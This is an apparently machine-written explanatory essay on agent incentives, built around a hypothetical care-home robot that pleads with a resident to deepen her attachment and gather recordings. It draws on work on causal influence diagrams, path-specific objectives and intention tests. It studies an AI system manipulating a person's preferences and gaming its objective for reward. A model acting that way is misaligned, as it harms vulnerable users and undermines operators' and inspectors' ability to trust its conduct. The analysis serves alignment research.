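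A different method suits programs that only make predictions. Suppose a program is rewarded for correctly predicting which residents will become less mobile. If staff respond to a prediction by keeping a woman in her chair, she may weaken and prove it right. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) analyses a proposal by Stuart Armstrong that would stop the program from being rewarded for this effect. A biased coin decides whether anyone reads each prediction. The program is rewarded for a correct prediction only if nobody reads it, so it can never gain reward by influencing staff. In a care home, however, staff would sometimes miss a warning that could have helped someone.

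*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) offers less hope of finding an ideal objective. In its model, an AI system can influence how a person's preferences change, so the same event may be good by her earlier preferences and bad by her later ones. For example, a woman who would have welcomed an outing in March might dread leaving her robot by June. The paper compares eight possible objectives for the system and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. With a path-specific objective, the designer doesn't have to decide how attached she should be, but still has to choose which version of her preferences sets the default.

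### The incentive to observe

A robot with no reason to change a woman's attachment may still have a reason to learn how strong it is. Suppose it doesn't know how attached she is before a bad evening, and strong and weak attachment are equally likely. Singing is then worth 5 on average, the same as ringing her sister. If the robot knew, it could sing when singing was worth 8 and ring her sister when singing was worth only 2, for an average of 6.5, so the value of information is 1.5.

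*Agent Incentives* gives a separate test for whether an agent benefits from observing something. The observation can be useful only if it tells the agent more than it already knows about a reward that its decision can affect. The 2019 paper describes software that recommends how much someone should eat, based on a step counter. The software has an incentive to observe the person's gym clothes, because dirty ones would reveal exercise that the counter had missed, but it has no incentive to control them, because dirtying them would not make her fitter. By the same reasoning, a care assistant could have an incentive to look in someone's laundry basket. Removing a sensor wouldn't necessarily stop a system from learning about the person, since it can often use other information to infer what it can't see.

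This incentive isn't always bad, because good personalisation depends on it. The test shows whether information would raise the score, but not whether the resident would benefit. A path-specific objective would also keep the bonus in the waking example, since the assistant can earn it without changing anything delicate about the resident.

### The operator's motive

The robot may also be able to collect data without relying on attachment. If the resident stays in, it can record her that afternoon. Suppose those recordings are worth 3. Pleading then scores 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 under the path-specific objective and the outing scores 9, so the robot pleads again. The designer could remove data from the reward or treat her afternoons as delicate too, but an operator that profits from the recordings has little reason to ask for either change.

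The operator can also restore the incentive to shape users without changing the objective. In the recommender experiment, pressure to shape users' tastes came from repeatedly copying the systems that scored best. A product team does something similar when it tests several versions of a robot and keeps the one whose users talk most. Even if each version had a path-specific objective, the team would still tend to select the one that happened to make people most attached. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for selection as well, and an operator would have to do the same. Otherwise, only outside limits, such as a duty of loyalty or a buyer's ban on secondary use, would address the problem.

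Anyone checking an operator's claims should therefore look at what the robot does as well as at the diagram. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents that work for someone over long periods, calls the diagram method descriptive because it uses a causal graph to identify what an agent has an incentive to do. The paper measures whether changing an incentive changes behaviour, and notes that an incentive has no effect if it never enters the agent's decision problem, however anyone describes it. For example, a privacy policy's promise not to encourage attachment would have no effect on a robot whose score did not depend on that promise.

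### Whether this amounts to respect

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of intention that helps to answer this. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would score at least as well were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If the outing also produced the attachment that pleading does, it would score 5 + 6 = 11, more than the 9 for pleading. The ordinary robot would then have no reason to plead, so by this definition it pleads in order to make her attached. The path-specific robot has no such intention.

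An inspector could try a version of this test on a real robot by guaranteeing it the data and seeing whether it stopped pleading. Ward and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4, a language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests it gave its first answer in order to get the user help. But when applied naively, the test also implied, misleadingly, that GPT-4 had translated instructions for making an explosive in order to teach the user how to make one.

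Removing the intention answers part of the complaint that the robot treats her merely as a means, because it no longer uses her attachment to get data. But people can wrong each other without intending to. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire would also destroy Alice's car. He didn't intend that, but Alice would hardly feel that he had respected her.

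In the ice cream game, an agent that sometimes acts at random may push the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path, since the way is now clear. Farquhar and colleagues say that in many cases we want an agent to adapt like this, which is true when the weather changes. But a decent person would stop to help, and nothing in this agent's objective gives it a reason to. Similarly, a good carer who noticed that a resident had stopped seeing her friends would try to help, but if the designer had classed the friendships as delicate, a path-specific robot would gain nothing by restoring them.

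The objective also doesn't protect her right to decide. If she says she would rather stay in, the robot will keep encouraging the outing unless its measure of help gives enough weight to her refusal.
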